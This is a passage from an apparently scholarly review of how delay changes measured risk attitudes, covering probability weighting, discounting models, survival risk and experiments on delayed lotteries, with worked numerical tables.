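Suppose that the true power of the utility function is 0.66 at every date, the value they estimated for immediate lotteries. If θ is the power they estimated for a given date, the weight on p is then

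w(p) = exp(−(0.66/θ) × (−ln p)^α).

This is Prelec's two-parameter function with β = 0.66/θ. The apparent rise in θ becomes a fall in pessimism:

| Estimate | Now | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism β | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity α | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

With a three-month delay, only the elevation of the probability weighting curve changes. With a twelve-month delay, the curve is higher and steeper. This raises the weight on a 50% chance from 0.45 to 0.52 and the weight on a 75% chance from 0.63 to 0.71, but the weight on a 5% chance only from 0.14 to 0.15.

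The individual lotteries don't follow this smooth curve closely. The median value of a 5% chance more than doubled over the year, while that of a 25% chance fell. The increase at 5% supports Kemel and Paraschiv's finding of optimism, and the fall at 25% resembles the 2011 result at 1/6, but neither is strong evidence because the medians come from 52 students. In all three experiments, people gave more weight to chances of one half or more when the lottery was delayed.

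### A curve for lotteries paid after three months

*The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* is a study of ambiguity, people's response to unknown probabilities, but it also contains a weighting curve for delayed lotteries. In its second experiment, 62 students in France answered questions about bets on a stock index and on the temperature in Paris and in a distant city, all for a day about three months ahead. Lotteries with known chances served as the benchmark. For half of the students, the questions were hypothetical. Of the other 31, the researchers selected one to receive the outcome of one choice, with the money available about three months later.

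Abdellaoui and colleagues first estimated utility from five lotteries with a 50% chance of the larger payoff, such as one paying €1,000 or €500. They then derived weights from lotteries on €1,000 with chances of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. The median power of the utility function was 0.75 in the group that could win money and 0.92 in the group with hypothetical payoffs, but the difference was not significant. In the group that could win money, the best fit of Prelec's function to the average weights had α = 0.67 and β = 0.76.

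This curve crosses the diagonal at a probability of about 65%, whereas Prelec puts the typical crossing at about one third. On its own, the curve would seem to show considerable optimism about delayed lotteries.

But the same students never valued immediate lotteries, so nothing shows how much of this optimism is due to the delay. The nearest comparison comes from the first experiment in the same paper, for which the researchers mention no delay. They asked 67 other students about drawing colored balls from an urn with known contents, for a prize of €25. The median parameters for that urn were α = 0.85 and β = 0.93. The two fitted curves give these weights:

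| Chance | €1,000 lotteries, paid after three months | €25 lotteries, no stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1/4 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 3/4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 7/8 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The delayed curve is higher at low probabilities and flatter overall, which is closer to Kemel and Paraschiv's increase in elevation than to the 2011 increase in sensitivity. However, the urn curve, which involved no three-month wait, crosses the diagonal at about 54% rather than the typical one third. These students were unusually optimistic even without the wait, so delay does not explain most of the delayed curve's distance from the typical crossing point.

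The other differences between the experiments are large enough to explain the rest. The second experiment had different participants and prizes 40 times as big. In the first, the researchers told every student that one of their choices would count, but in the second only one participant in 31 could win. Someone who partly combined that small chance with the chances in the lottery would put too much weight on winning, as in the earlier example of random payment. The paper shows how one group weighted chances three months ahead, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the delay.

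### How many people and how long a delay

A small experiment can miss a change in utility that is big enough to explain the whole effect. Take the participant from the previous section, whose certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of €100 rose from €36.9 to €44.2. If her weight had stayed at 0.45, her utility power would have had to rise from 0.80 to 0.98 to produce that increase.

In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, the standard deviation of the individual powers in the group with real payments was 0.56. If an experimenter measures each person at two dates and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the change in the power also has a standard deviation of 0.56. With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is then about ±0.16. An experiment of that size would only just detect a rise of 0.18. An estimated rise of 0.10 would not be significant, although it would explain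 more than half of the effect. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 480 people.

The same difficulty arises with low chances, which are the ones that distinguish elevation from sensitivity. In the urn experiment, the middle half of the students gave a 1/8 chance a weight between 0.12 and 0.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.19. With 50 people and the same correlation, the confidence interval for a change in that weight extends about 0.05 on either side of the estimate. The more sensitive curve in the first table lowers the weight on a 1/6 chance by only 0.03. To tell whether delay raises or straightens the curve, an experimenter needs either several hundred participants or several lotteries with small chances, whose errors partly average out.

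The delays studied have been short, up to twelve months in Idzikowska and colleagues' experiment and about three months in both the French experiment and Noussair and Wu's. In the reworked Warsaw estimates, about three-quarters of the fall in pessimism over a year had already happened after three months. If that holds more generally, it would be a mistake to extrapolate linearly from a few months to ten years. Sensitivity, by contrast, showed no increase at three months and a clear one at twelve. Data on two delays from one group of students can't show whether either change continues beyond twelve months, and decisions about pensions, medical treatment or the climate involve waits many times longer.

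## Valuing a delayed lottery in today's money

A start-up investor gives up cash today for a chance of a large payoff years later. Present certainty equivalents suit such choices, but researchers who use them have to estimate discounting together with utility and probability weighting.

The usual formula, u(C) = D(t) × w(p) × u(x), assumes that the discount factor and the probability weight multiply each other. Somasundaram and Eli did not assume this. They gave each combination of chance and date its own weight:

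u(C) = w_t(p) × u(x).

A sure payment at date t also has a weight, w_t(1), which is below 1 if people discount the future. Under the usual formula, this weight equals the discount factor D(t).

### A €100 prize in Paris

Because Somasundaram and Eli held every draw at the end of the session, only the payment date varied. The mean present certainty equivalents of the 47 students they analyzed, in euros, were:

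| Chance of €100 | Paid tomorrow | Paid in 2 months | Paid in 4 months | Fall over 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 28% |
| 25% | 15.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 19% |
| 50% | 29.5 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 20% |
| 75% | 47.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 19% |
| 95% | 66.5 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 21% |

The differences between dates were not significant when the chance of winning was 5% or 25%. For larger chances, most of the differences between tomorrow and a later date were significant. Somasundaram and Eli concluded that people hardly react to delay when the chance of winning is small and react more as the chance grows. They found the same pattern in an online study of 198 business students in Madrid.

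The last column suggests a simpler interpretation. Over four months, the 5% chance lost only €2 and the 95% chance lost €13.90, but the 5% chance lost a larger share of its value. Applying the same discount factor to every lottery would also take few euros from a lottery that is worth little. Small differences are also hard to detect because the students' values for the 5% chance had a standard deviation of about €8.

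Other lotteries in the experiment are hard to reconcile with a single discount factor. A 25% chance of €25, and otherwise nothing, lost 39% of its value over four months, as did a 25% chance of €50. A lottery that paid €100 with a 25% chance and otherwise €75 lost only 4%. Psychologists call this tendency to discount small sums more steeply than large ones the magnitude effect. The range of sure amounts on offer can exaggerate it. Someone may prefer €60 tomorrow to at least €75 in four months, but she cannot show this preference if the list of sure amounts starts at €75.

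### Separating pessimism from waiting

Somasundaram and Eli estimated the power of the utility function separately for each payment date. The averages were 0.84 for tomorrow, 0.85 for two months and 0.86 for four months, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.61). However, their equation for the delayed lotteries does not discount the lower payoff, so the estimated powers may partly reflect the effect of waiting.

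The average weights for chances of one half or more fell with delay. This looks like growing pessimism, but the weights include discounting, which a researcher can remove by dividing each one by the weight of a sure payment on the same date. When Somasundaram and Eli fitted a rank-dependent model with one weighting curve for all dates, they estimated a discount rate of 4.4% a month. At that rate, a sure payment has a weight of about 0.92 after two months and 0.84 after four. Dividing by these numbers gives:

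| Chance of €100 | Weight, tomorrow | Weight, 2 months | Weight, 4 months | 2 months, divided | 4 months, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

After the division, the four-month weights are within 0.03 of those for tomorrow, and the apparent pessimism is gone. This does not prove that delay left the students' attitudes unchanged, because the 4.4% comes from a model that assumes the same weighting curve at every date, so using it tends to bring the curves together. If the true weight of a sure payment in four months were 0.75, the divided weight on a 50% chance would be 0.43, and the students would look more optimistic about delayed lotteries, as in the same-date experiments.

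### Why the discount rate depends on the model

Somasundaram and Eli also fitted six models to their data and compared them with the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The table omits the weighted temporal utility model, which lets both the weighting curve and the utility function change with the date. Its score was 17,250 and its discount rate was 1.8% a month. The last column is calculated from each model's estimates.

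| Model | Score | Monthly discount rate | Value tomorrow of a sure €100 four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | 18,012 | 5.2% | €67 |
| Discounted rank-dependent utility | 17,550 | 4.4% | €73 |
| Probability–time trade-off | 17,414 | 1.1% | €69 |
| Halevy's model | 17,374 | 2.7% | €69 |
| Range and sign dependent utility | 17,239 | 0.01% | €62 |

The two models at the top treat risk and delay separately, and they fit worst. In the other three, delay affects the probability weight, for instance through doubt about whether a payment will arrive. Under range and sign dependent utility, the discount rate can also depend on the size of the payoffs. Somasundaram and Eli emphasize that the estimated discount rate falls once a model allows for the interaction between risk and time, and they advise policy makers to account for this when measuring pure impatience.

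In all five models a sure €100 loses between 27% and 38% of its value over four months, so the fall does not mean that the students were patient. In the models with low rates, most of that loss comes from something else. Halevy's model includes a 0.2% monthly chance of non-payment, and a weighting curve that is very steep near certainty magnifies this risk. In range and sign dependent utility, nearly all the discounting is in the part of the rate that depends on the amount, which is about 2% a month for €100. The split matters much more to someone who could remove the doubt about payment, such as a bank that guarantees it, than to someone who only wants to know what the students would accept tomorrow.

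The separate estimates for each date showed no change in the curvature of utility. However, weighted temporal utility fitted almost as well as the best model in the comparison, and its estimates imply that utility becomes more curved for later payments.

### Waiting as the price of safety

In the Berlin experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated discounting without sure amounts. They first estimated the utility and weighting curves from 12 lists in which a riskier and a safer lottery both paid immediately. They then postponed the payment of the safer lottery but still held the draw right after the session. For example, a student might choose between a lottery that paid €500 or €220 now and one that paid €400 or €300 in twelve months. Her switching point in such a list shows how much waiting she will accept to get the safer lottery.

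When the chance of the higher payoffs is zero, the example is a choice between €220 now and €300 in a year. About 60% of the students took the €220, which implies a discount rate of at least 36% a year if utility is linear.

Other lists postponed both payments, and the students took the sooner, riskier lottery less often in these than when it paid at once. With constant discounting, a student should choose the same way whether the payments come now and in three months or in nine and twelve months. Abdellaoui and colleagues modelled the difference by multiplying the utility of any later payment by an additional factor, which they estimated at 0.972. With their utility function, that is like losing about 5% of the money. Some earlier experiments had found that such present bias disappears when payoffs are risky, but here it persisted, even though the students received every payment by bank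 transfer three days after the stated date.

The effect is small and not universal. Individual estimates differed significantly from "no present bias" for 42 of the 100 students. In Paris, where the earliest payment came a day after the session, 17 students were more patient about sure payments in the future than about those starting the next day, and 18 were less patient.

Allowing for probability weighting raised the Berlin discount rate from 5.9% to 14.1% a year because it raised the estimated power of the utility function from 0.27 to 0.51. Suppose someone finds €220 now as good as €300 in a year. With a power of 0.27, the utility of €220 is 92% of the utility of €300, so she discounts future utility by 8% over the year. With a power of 0.51, it is 85%, so the same choice implies that she discounts future utility by 15%.

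In Paris, allowing for probability weighting slightly lowered the discount rate, from 5.2% to 4.4% a month. This is compatible with the Berlin result because the Paris students were less pessimistic. Their fitted curve gives a 37% chance a weight of 0.44, against 0.25 in Berlin. Because there was so little pessimism to mistake for curved utility, the power of the utility function barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55. The Paris estimates fell more when the weighting curve could vary with delay, which Abdellaoui and colleagues did not try. Their 14.1% may therefore partly reflect doubt about payment, although the research center guaranteed the money and gave winners a signed certificate.

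### Multiplying two discounts

Psychologists usually skip the utility function and describe how much value an amount loses because of delay and because of risk. Measure the delay D in months and the risk by the odds against winning, θ = (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for a 50% chance and 9 for a 10% chance. A common formula for the value today of an amount A is

V = A / [(1 + kD)^s × (1 + hθ)^s].

Here k measures how steeply a person discounts for delay and h how steeply she discounts for risk, while s changes the shape of both curves. The additive formula instead subtracts separate losses for delay and risk from A. Ariana Vanderveldt, Leonard Green and Joel Myerson compared the two formulas in *Discounting of Monetary Rewards That Are Both Delayed and Probabilistic* (2015). In two experiments, people chose between a smaller, immediate, certain sum and a larger, delayed, uncertain one. The additive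 formula could not account for how delay and probability interacted, while the multiplicative formula fitted very well.

Białaszek, Marcowski and Cox (2020), in *Comparison of multiplicative and additive hyperbolic and hyperboloid discounting models*, compared ten versions of these formulas. In their first experiment, 62 students valued 25 combinations of delay and probability for a gain of 1,500 PLN. The multiplicative versions did better for at least 95% of these students, and for about 81% of another 62 who valued losses. With the median estimates for gains (k = 0.10, h = 7.28, s = 0.61), the formula gives these values in PLN:

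| Chance of 1,500 PLN | Paid now | Paid in two years | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 711 | 789 |
| 80% | 797 | 378 | 419 |
| 10% | 116 | 55 | 61 |

An additive formula with the same numbers would subtract 789 PLN for the wait in every row. A 10% chance in two years would then have a negative value, although nobody can lose money on it.

Psychologists use "interaction" here to mean that the proportional loss is the same in each row, so the loss in money is smaller when the lottery is worth less. Economists usually reserve the word for departures from this constant proportion. Much of the pattern in the Paris certainty equivalents is an interaction only in the psychologists' sense.

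The formula also predicts that delay does not change a lottery's certainty equivalent when both are paid on the same date, because the delay discount cancels. A good fit to 25 values ranging from 1,500 PLN to almost nothing does not rule out the modest rise in risk tolerance with delay that same-date experiments have found.

These studies also raise the question of whether people care more about risk than about delay. Vanderveldt (2012), in *Discounting of Hypothetical Monetary Outcomes that are Both Delayed and Probabilistic*, suggested that probability may have more weight. Białaszek and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the ranges an experimenter picks, because probabilities usually cover nearly the whole scale, whereas delays stop at some arbitrary point. In their second experiment, a sure gain in five years was about as attractive as a 50% chance of the same gain now.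 In a study with delays of up to five years and chances down to 10%, the largest risk would therefore lower a gain's value much more than the longest delay would. All of these studies used hypothetical money.

### Whether the delay or the risk comes first

Participants in Öncüler and Onay's study valued a future gamble more highly when they adjusted for the delay first and then for the risk than when they did the reverse. The order would not matter if each adjustment multiplied the value by a fixed factor. A direct valuation of the gamble was close to the delay-first value.

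The earlier participant, with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.8, values an immediate 50% chance of €100 at €45. If the gamble is delayed by a year and she adjusts for risk before discounting, she values it at €36 today. If she instead values the delayed gamble directly at €40 today, dividing by 0.8 gives an equivalent of a sure €50 next year. Because €50 is more than €45, she looks more risk tolerant about the delayed gamble than about the immediate one. The same gap can look like patience, and Epper and Fehr-Duda list several studies in which people were more patient about risky payoffs than about sure ones.

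A later experiment with 203 students covered losses as well as gains. For each student and each delay, the researchers first found the chance of an immediate 1,500 PLN that the student judged as good as the full sum after the delay. For the longest delay, ten years, it was about 28% for the group. They then combined each delay with its matching chance, so that neither would have a stronger effect. The students valued these lotteries either directly, considering delay and risk together, or in two steps, with delay first or risk first. For gains delayed by two years or more, the risk-first values were lower than the other two. For losses, the order of the two steps made no significant difference, but the students judged the losses worse when they valued them directly, at 890 PLN on average against 830 PLN with delay first and 815 PLN with risk first.

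The researchers explain the order effect for gains by two effects of prize size. A large prize loses a smaller share of its value to delay than a small one does (the magnitude effect), but a larger share to risk. With invented numbers, for example, someone who adjusts for risk first might cut 1,500 PLN to 600 and then halve that because of the wait, ending at 300. If she adjusts for the delay first, she might keep 60%, which is 900, and then keep 45% of that because of the risk, ending at 405. Losses show neither effect of size, which fits the lack of an order effect for losses. A difficulty for this explanation is that when Vanderveldt combined delay and risk, prize size consistently affected discounting for risk but not for delay.

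Konstantinidis, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2017), in *Exploring the decision dynamics of risky intertemporal choice*, hid the amount, probability and delay of each gamble behind boxes on a screen to record which information people looked at. The 62 students clicked to open the boxes before stating a present certainty equivalent. They usually looked at the amount first, then the probability and last the delay. Öncüler and Onay, using a similar method, had found that people looked at the delay before the probability.

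In a follow-up experiment, Konstantinidis and colleagues had 40 people value the same gambles in two steps, requiring them to consider the delay first in some trials and the probability first in others. Putting the delay first raised their valuations only when the chance of winning was small. When people could choose the order, though, they asked for the probability first in 68.5% of trials, and more often when the prize was large.

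Whether people discount the prize or consider the risk first matters when a researcher converts present certainty equivalents into same-date ones. If people discount first, the right discount rate is the one for the full prize, which Idzikowska and colleagues used. If people first reduce the gamble to a small sure sum, the higher rate for small sums applies. That higher rate could explain part of the low values the study's participants gave to delayed gambles with a small chance of winning.

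### Lotteries that pay on several dates

The order of discounting and probability weighting also matters when one lottery can pay on different dates. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lottery pays €60 today or €60 in three months. Assume there is no discounting, utility is linear, and a 50% chance has a weight of 0.45. Someone who values each date separately sees two 50% chances of €60, worth €27 each, or €54 in total. Someone who first works out the present value of each possible result finds that it is €60 either way, so she faces no risk and values the lottery at €60.

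Lampe and Weber (2021), in *Intertemporal Prospect Theory*, found more support for the second method than the first, unlike Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger. Participants from a representative Dutch panel valued 48 lotteries with payments now, in three months and in six months. Lampe and Weber fitted the utility, weighting and discount functions to 36 lotteries that have the same value under either method, then used them to predict the valuations of the other 12. Weighting the chances of present values gave better predictions with all 12 combinations of functions they tried.

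Lampe and Weber argue that the earlier experiment favored the separate method because participants saw nearly identical choice lists one after another and may have tried to be consistent. A weakness of their own data is that they kept only 100 of the 378 people who finished, dropping those who reported confusion or inattention or answered very fast, though they report that the full sample leads to the same conclusion. Only 27 of the 100 could win money from their choices.

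## Why delay changes the measured attitude

A promise of €100 in a year is less safe than €100 in hand. The payer may go bankrupt, the payment may get lost in the mail, or the recipient may be unable to collect. Yoram Halevy (2008) used this idea to explain why people are especially impatient about the near future, and Epper and Fehr-Duda extended it to risk attitudes. In their account, a person has the same utility and weighting functions at every date. Delay adds only the risk that she won't receive the money, which is enough to change her choices between lotteries and sure amounts if she weights probabilities in a certain way.

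### Common-ratio violations

The account starts from Kahneman and Tversky's finding that most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but reverse that preference in a second pair with both chances divided by four. Economists call this reversal a common-ratio violation. A weighting curve produces such violations when scaling down two probabilities brings their weights closer together in proportion. For a probability q smaller than p, and any λ between 0 and 1,

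w(q)/w(p) < w(λq)/w(λp).

Prelec's function has this property whenever α is below 1. The examples here use linear utility, α = 0.5 and β = 1, so w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)). An 80% chance then has 62% of the weight of certainty. A 20% chance has a weight of 0.28, which is 91% of the weight of a 25% chance. The $4,000 lottery is therefore worth about $2,490 in the first pair, less than the sure $3,000. In the second pair it is worth $1,125, more than the other lottery's $924.

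### How survival risk bends the weighting curve

Suppose that a promised payment survives each period with probability s, so that it survives t periods with probability s^t. A lottery pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise. A person who doubts the payment sees three possible outcomes: x with probability p·s^t, y with probability (1 − p)·s^t, and nothing with probability 1 − s^t. If the utility of nothing is 0, rank-dependent utility gives the lottery a present value of

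D(t) × {w(p·s^t) × [u(x) − u(y)] + w(s^t) × u(y)}.

Taking w(s^t) out of the brackets turns this into

D(t)·w(s^t) × {[w(p·s^t)/w(s^t)] × [u(x) − u(y)] + u(y)}.

This has the same form as the ordinary formula for a delayed lottery. An experimenter who ignores survival risk will therefore treat D(t)·w(s^t) as the discount factor and w(p·s^t)/w(s^t) as the weight on p. Setting the larger probability to 1 and λ to s^t in the inequality for common-ratio violations shows that this observed weight is greater than w(p). If w is a power of p, as under expected utility, survival risk does not change the observed weight.

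The certainty equivalents of three lotteries show how strong the effect can be:

| Chance of €100 | Paid today | Same-date, one period, s = 0.97 | Same-date, two periods, s = 0.8 | Present, two periods, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €22 | €26 | €37 | €19 |
| 50% | €43 | €51 | €67 | €34 |
| 90% | €72 | €82 | €93 | €48 |

With s = 0.8, a 50% chance of €100 in two periods is worth €67 to her in money due on the same day and €34 in money today. The first figure makes her look more risk tolerant than she is without a delay, and the second makes her look less so, although her preferences have not changed. The two figures are consistent because she would accept €51 today for a "sure" €100 in two periods, and €34 is 67% of €51.

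Even a 3% chance of non-payment raises the same-date figure from €43 to €51, because the weighting curve is steep near certainty. It can also reverse a choice. Offered €45 for sure or a 50% chance of €100 today, this person takes the €45. When both options are delayed by one period and s = 0.97, the €45 is worth €38 to her today and the lottery is worth €43, so she chooses the lottery. The sure amount loses more value because it was the only option that was certain.

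### How much doubt the account needs

Epper and Fehr-Duda checked whether plausible doubts could produce the effects that experimenters have measured. They used the same preferences for every study (α = 0.5, β = 0.95, a utility power of 0.8 and pure discounting of 10% a year) and estimated only the annual survival probability. Their estimates ranged from 0.825 to 0.947. Islam, Diecidue and Hardardottir (2022) ran an experiment to measure this probability and found an average of 0.934.

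The lowest estimate, 0.825, comes from the curve for lotteries paid after three months in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*. It depends on the starting curve that Epper and Fehr-Duda assumed, which is less optimistic than the one from the same paper's urn experiment. If we start from the urn curve instead, survival risk would have to reach about 24% in three months to raise the weight on a 50% chance to the delayed level of 0.55, and few students can have expected that many payments to fail.

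A separate survey links estimated survival risk to the doubts people report. Epper and Fehr-Duda gave 282 German-speaking Swiss adults choices about sooner and later payments and about lotteries, then asked which doubts had influenced their choices between dates. About 24% mentioned at least one, such as the money not arriving or the organizers being untrustworthy. These people discounted delayed payments more steeply, and their average estimated survival probability was 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the others. The difference remained clear when the researchers let preferences vary between individuals.

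The two groups valued the lotteries alike, which suggests similar weighting curves. But these lotteries had no stated delay, so the survey links doubt to impatience and not to tolerance of delayed risk. People may also have named a doubt afterwards to justify an impatient choice.

The account also implies that the same-date certainty equivalent keeps rising at longer delays. With s = 0.9 a year and the example curve, a 50% chance of €100 has a certainty equivalent of €43 now, €50 after three months, €57 after a year and €74 after ten years. Most of the first year's rise comes early, as it did in the reworked Warsaw estimates. The ten-year figure would mean strong risk seeking at even odds, but no experiment has tested that prediction.

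Risk tolerance keeps rising with delay only if the full common-ratio property holds. As Epper and Fehr-Duda point out, a weaker form, in which people only give extra weight to certainty, is enough to make them more risk tolerant about the future than about the present. If people weight every chance short of certainty at 80% of its probability, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.4 today and an observed weight of 0.5 at every future date, because the 80% cancels. Risk tolerance would then jump once and stay constant. In Noussair and Wu's small treatment with two future dates, people took more risk at the later one, which favors a continued rise.

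### Certainty under delay, immediacy under risk

If people treat delayed payments as risky, adding a stated risk should weaken their preference for immediate money. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) asked people to choose between $50 and $55 due four weeks later, with the results that Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, reports:

| Share choosing the earlier $50 | $50 now, $55 in 4 weeks | $50 in 26 weeks, $55 in 30 weeks |
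|---|---|---|
| Both payments certain | 82% | 37% |
| Both payments have a 50% chance | 39% | 33% |

Adding the same stated risk or the same delay to both payments removes most of the preference for the earlier one. Survival risk explains both effects. With s = 0.9 a year and no other reason for impatience, a four-week wait lowers a payment's value to the person in the examples by about 9% if the alternative is certain money now. The reduction is about 2% if the wait starts in 26 weeks, and 0.5% if it starts now but each payment has only a 50% chance of being made.

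Weber and Chapman (2005) found a similar asymmetry in the amounts people would accept immediately instead of a hypothetical later payment. With a long delay, a sure $100 lost 59% of its value, while a 50% chance of $100 lost 39%. The corresponding losses in the two-period example are 49% and 21%.

Reddinger tested the interaction with work instead of money. Participants divided 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays a week apart. They chose the split on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work began. In the standard version, each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect. Reddinger estimated that these participants multiplied the weight on future effort by 0.895 relative to effort on the same day. When a decision was certain to take effect, the factor was 0.281, so participants postponed far more of the work that was about to start.

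This result matters for experiments on delayed lotteries, most of which pay for one randomly selected choice. If a participant fully combined a 10% chance of payment with the lottery's chances, even immediate money would be risky, so a little survival risk would change almost nothing. The person in the examples would then value a 50% chance of €100 at €81 both today and after one period with s = 0.97. Participants evidently don't combine the chances fully, but partial combining could still make the measured effect of delay too small.

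Weber and Chapman tested whether delay removes the preference for certainty by offering a choice between a sure sum and an option with a 1% chance of paying nothing. When the outcome was immediate, 85% of people took the sure sum, compared with 76% for a one-year delay and 82% for a 25-year delay. The survival account predicts a larger drop. With an annual survival probability of s = 0.9, the observed weight on a 99% chance rises from 0.90 today to 0.98 after a year and 0.997 after 25 years, so the 1% chance of getting nothing should hardly matter after a delay. However, the payoffs were hypothetical, and people may not have taken a 25-year delay seriously.

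The €9 and €12 experiment by Baucells and Heukamp fits better. A three-month delay lowered the share choosing the sure €9 by 15 points. When both chances were scaled down by the same factor, 78% chose the larger prize without a delay and 79% with it. With s = 0.97, the observed weight on an 80% chance rises from 62% to 72% of the weight on certainty, while the weight on a 20% chance stays at 91% of the weight on a 25% chance. Survival risk should therefore change choices that involve certainty and leave the others nearly unchanged, as the delay did here.

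### Falling discount rates in the same people

The observed discount factor, D(t)·w(s^t), also explains falling discount rates. With s = 0.8 and no pure discounting, a sure payment loses 38% of its value in the first period and only 18% of what remains in the second. If survival risk causes this decline, people with the strongest common-ratio violations should also have the most sharply falling discount rates.

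Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) tested this with students whose average annual discount rate was 37% for a two-month delay and 30% for a four-month delay. Discount rates fell more among students whose weighting curves implied stronger common-ratio violations. No other variable they examined, including age, gender, investment experience and cognitive ability, was significantly related to the decline. This strongly supports a common cause of the violations and the decline, although a general tendency to respond too little to any number, whether a probability or a delay, could also produce this relationship.

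The account also predicts that the same people should show the largest increase in risk tolerance with delay. Epper and Fehr-Duda leave testing this to future experiments.

### The budget experiment and the reply

Andreoni and Sprenger argue that probability weighting can't explain how people combine risk and time. Their students divided budgets of 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the sooner one. Each student made 84 decisions under six combinations of payment probabilities. The researchers rolled dice for the uncertain payments right after the session, so preferences about when the dice were rolled could not affect the choices.

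One comparison had two conditions. In the first, the sooner and later payments were both certain, and in the second, each had an independent 50% chance. If a person weights the lottery at each date separately, w(0.5) multiplies both payments and cancels, so she should divide her budget the same way in both conditions. Survival risk could produce a difference, because it can reduce the value of a certain later payment more than that of an uncertain one. But the relative weights would not depend on the interest rate, so the same condition should lead to larger sooner payments at every rate.

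When waiting earned no interest, the students instead put more money in the sooner payment if both payments were certain than if they were risky. At high interest rates, they put less in the sooner payment if both were certain. They put everything on a single date in 81% of the certain budgets but only 26% of the risky ones.

In Andreoni and Sprenger's other comparisons, students favored certain payments at either date. They gave the sooner payment about 15 percentage points more of the budget when the sooner and later payments had chances of 100% and 80% than when the chances were 50% and 40%. They favored a certain later payment by about 16 points. Weighting could produce these shifts, but the students who showed them also tended to violate the prediction in the first comparison, and separate weighting cannot explain those violations. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore proposed a direct preference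 for certainty.

In a 2015 reply, Epper and Fehr-Duda showed that rank-dependent utility can account for the results and argued that it does so better than several other models. Their explanation relies on a preference for getting something at one date over risking everything on a single draw. Rank-dependent utility implies this preference in sufficiently pessimistic people if they apply its decision weights to the combined outcomes of both dates.

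Suppose the person in the examples counts the later money at 98% of its amount. If both payments are certain, she takes all $20 at the sooner date when there is no interest and all of it at the later date when interest is 5%. If each payment instead has an independent 50% chance and there is no interest, putting everything on the sooner date is worth $8.70 to her. Splitting the money evenly gives her a 75% chance of getting at least one payment and a 25% chance of getting both, which she values at about $8.84. She also prefers a roughly even split at 5% interest, so her choices cross over as the students' did. But at rates above about 7% she would put everything on the later date, so this simple version doesn't match the behavior of the students, who kept splitting their money at high rates.

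The disagreement thus depends on whether people weight each date's lottery or whole streams of payments, and experiments on that question have produced conflicting results. The reply defends probability weighting in general, but it doesn't show that doubts about payment matter in this experiment, where all the students said they expected to receive their money. The experiment also shows that certainty can make a payment more attractive even when it isn't immediate, since the "sooner" payment was itself a week away.

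### What happens when the draw is made now

So far, the examples have assumed that the draw takes place on the payment date. If the draw takes place at the session, the risk comes in two stages: the person first learns whether she has won, and later whether the money arrives. Epper and Fehr-Duda assume that she then weights each stage by itself and multiplies the weights. The lottery's value is

D(t)·w(s^t) × {w(p) × [u(x) − u(y)] + u(y)}.

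The observed weight on p is now w(p), as for an immediate lottery. Her same-date certainty equivalent for a 50% chance stays at €43 whatever the delay. With s = 0.8 and two periods, its present value is €22 instead of €34. If she instead multiplies the chances first and weights the result, her same-date certainty equivalent is €67 whatever the draw date.

The Paris experiment by Somasundaram and Eli, which held every draw at the session, suggests that people value delayed prospects in stages. In the example, a person who combines the chances discounts a 10% chance of €100 by 13% over two periods and a 90% chance by 34%, while a person who works in stages discounts both by 49%. The Paris students' values fell by a similar percentage for most chances and by a larger one for the smallest, which is closer to valuation in stages. This kind of valuation also explains why people who adjust for risk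 before delay give lower values. They apply w(p) and then w(s^t), as if the draw were early. With s = 0.937, Epper and Fehr-Duda's version predicts values of $34 and $37 for the two orders, where Öncüler and Onay observed about $36 and $40.

Kemel and Paraschiv's result contradicts staged valuation, because risk tolerance rose with delay even though they controlled for the timing of the draw. An immediate payment requires an immediate draw, so if they used the same draw date for all payments, the draw for delayed payments was early too. Survival risk would then raise risk tolerance only in people who combine it with the risk of the draw. Either their participants combined the two risks, or something other than survival risk increased their risk tolerance.

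A person who combines the chances, however, has no reason to prefer a late draw, and Epper and Fehr-Duda say their model explains why some people do. They cite an experiment by Arai (1997), who asked people how strongly they preferred an immediate or a late draw for various gambles, on a scale from 0 to 30 where 15 meant indifference and higher numbers favored the late draw. The preference for a late draw was stronger for smaller chances and longer delays, as valuation in stages predicts. The average was 17.8 for a 5% chance with a ten-year delay and 12.3 for a 95% chance with a three-month delay. But the model predicts a preference for the late draw in all 12 cases, and the average was below 15 in four of them, possibly because people wanted to know their income early.

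*Temporal Risk Resolution*, by Öncüler and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with the staged version, because its participants were more pessimistic about late draws. People do dislike compound risks on average, but at low chances they dislike them less than Epper and Fehr-Duda's model requires. In an experiment used to test the model, people valued a 1/12 chance of €50 at €9.91 when one draw settled it and €9.25 when two draws did, while the model predicts €11.18 and €7.18. The fit is better for a 50% chance, which people valued at €22.65 and €20.72, compared with predictions of €22.67 and €19.05.

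### Other explanations

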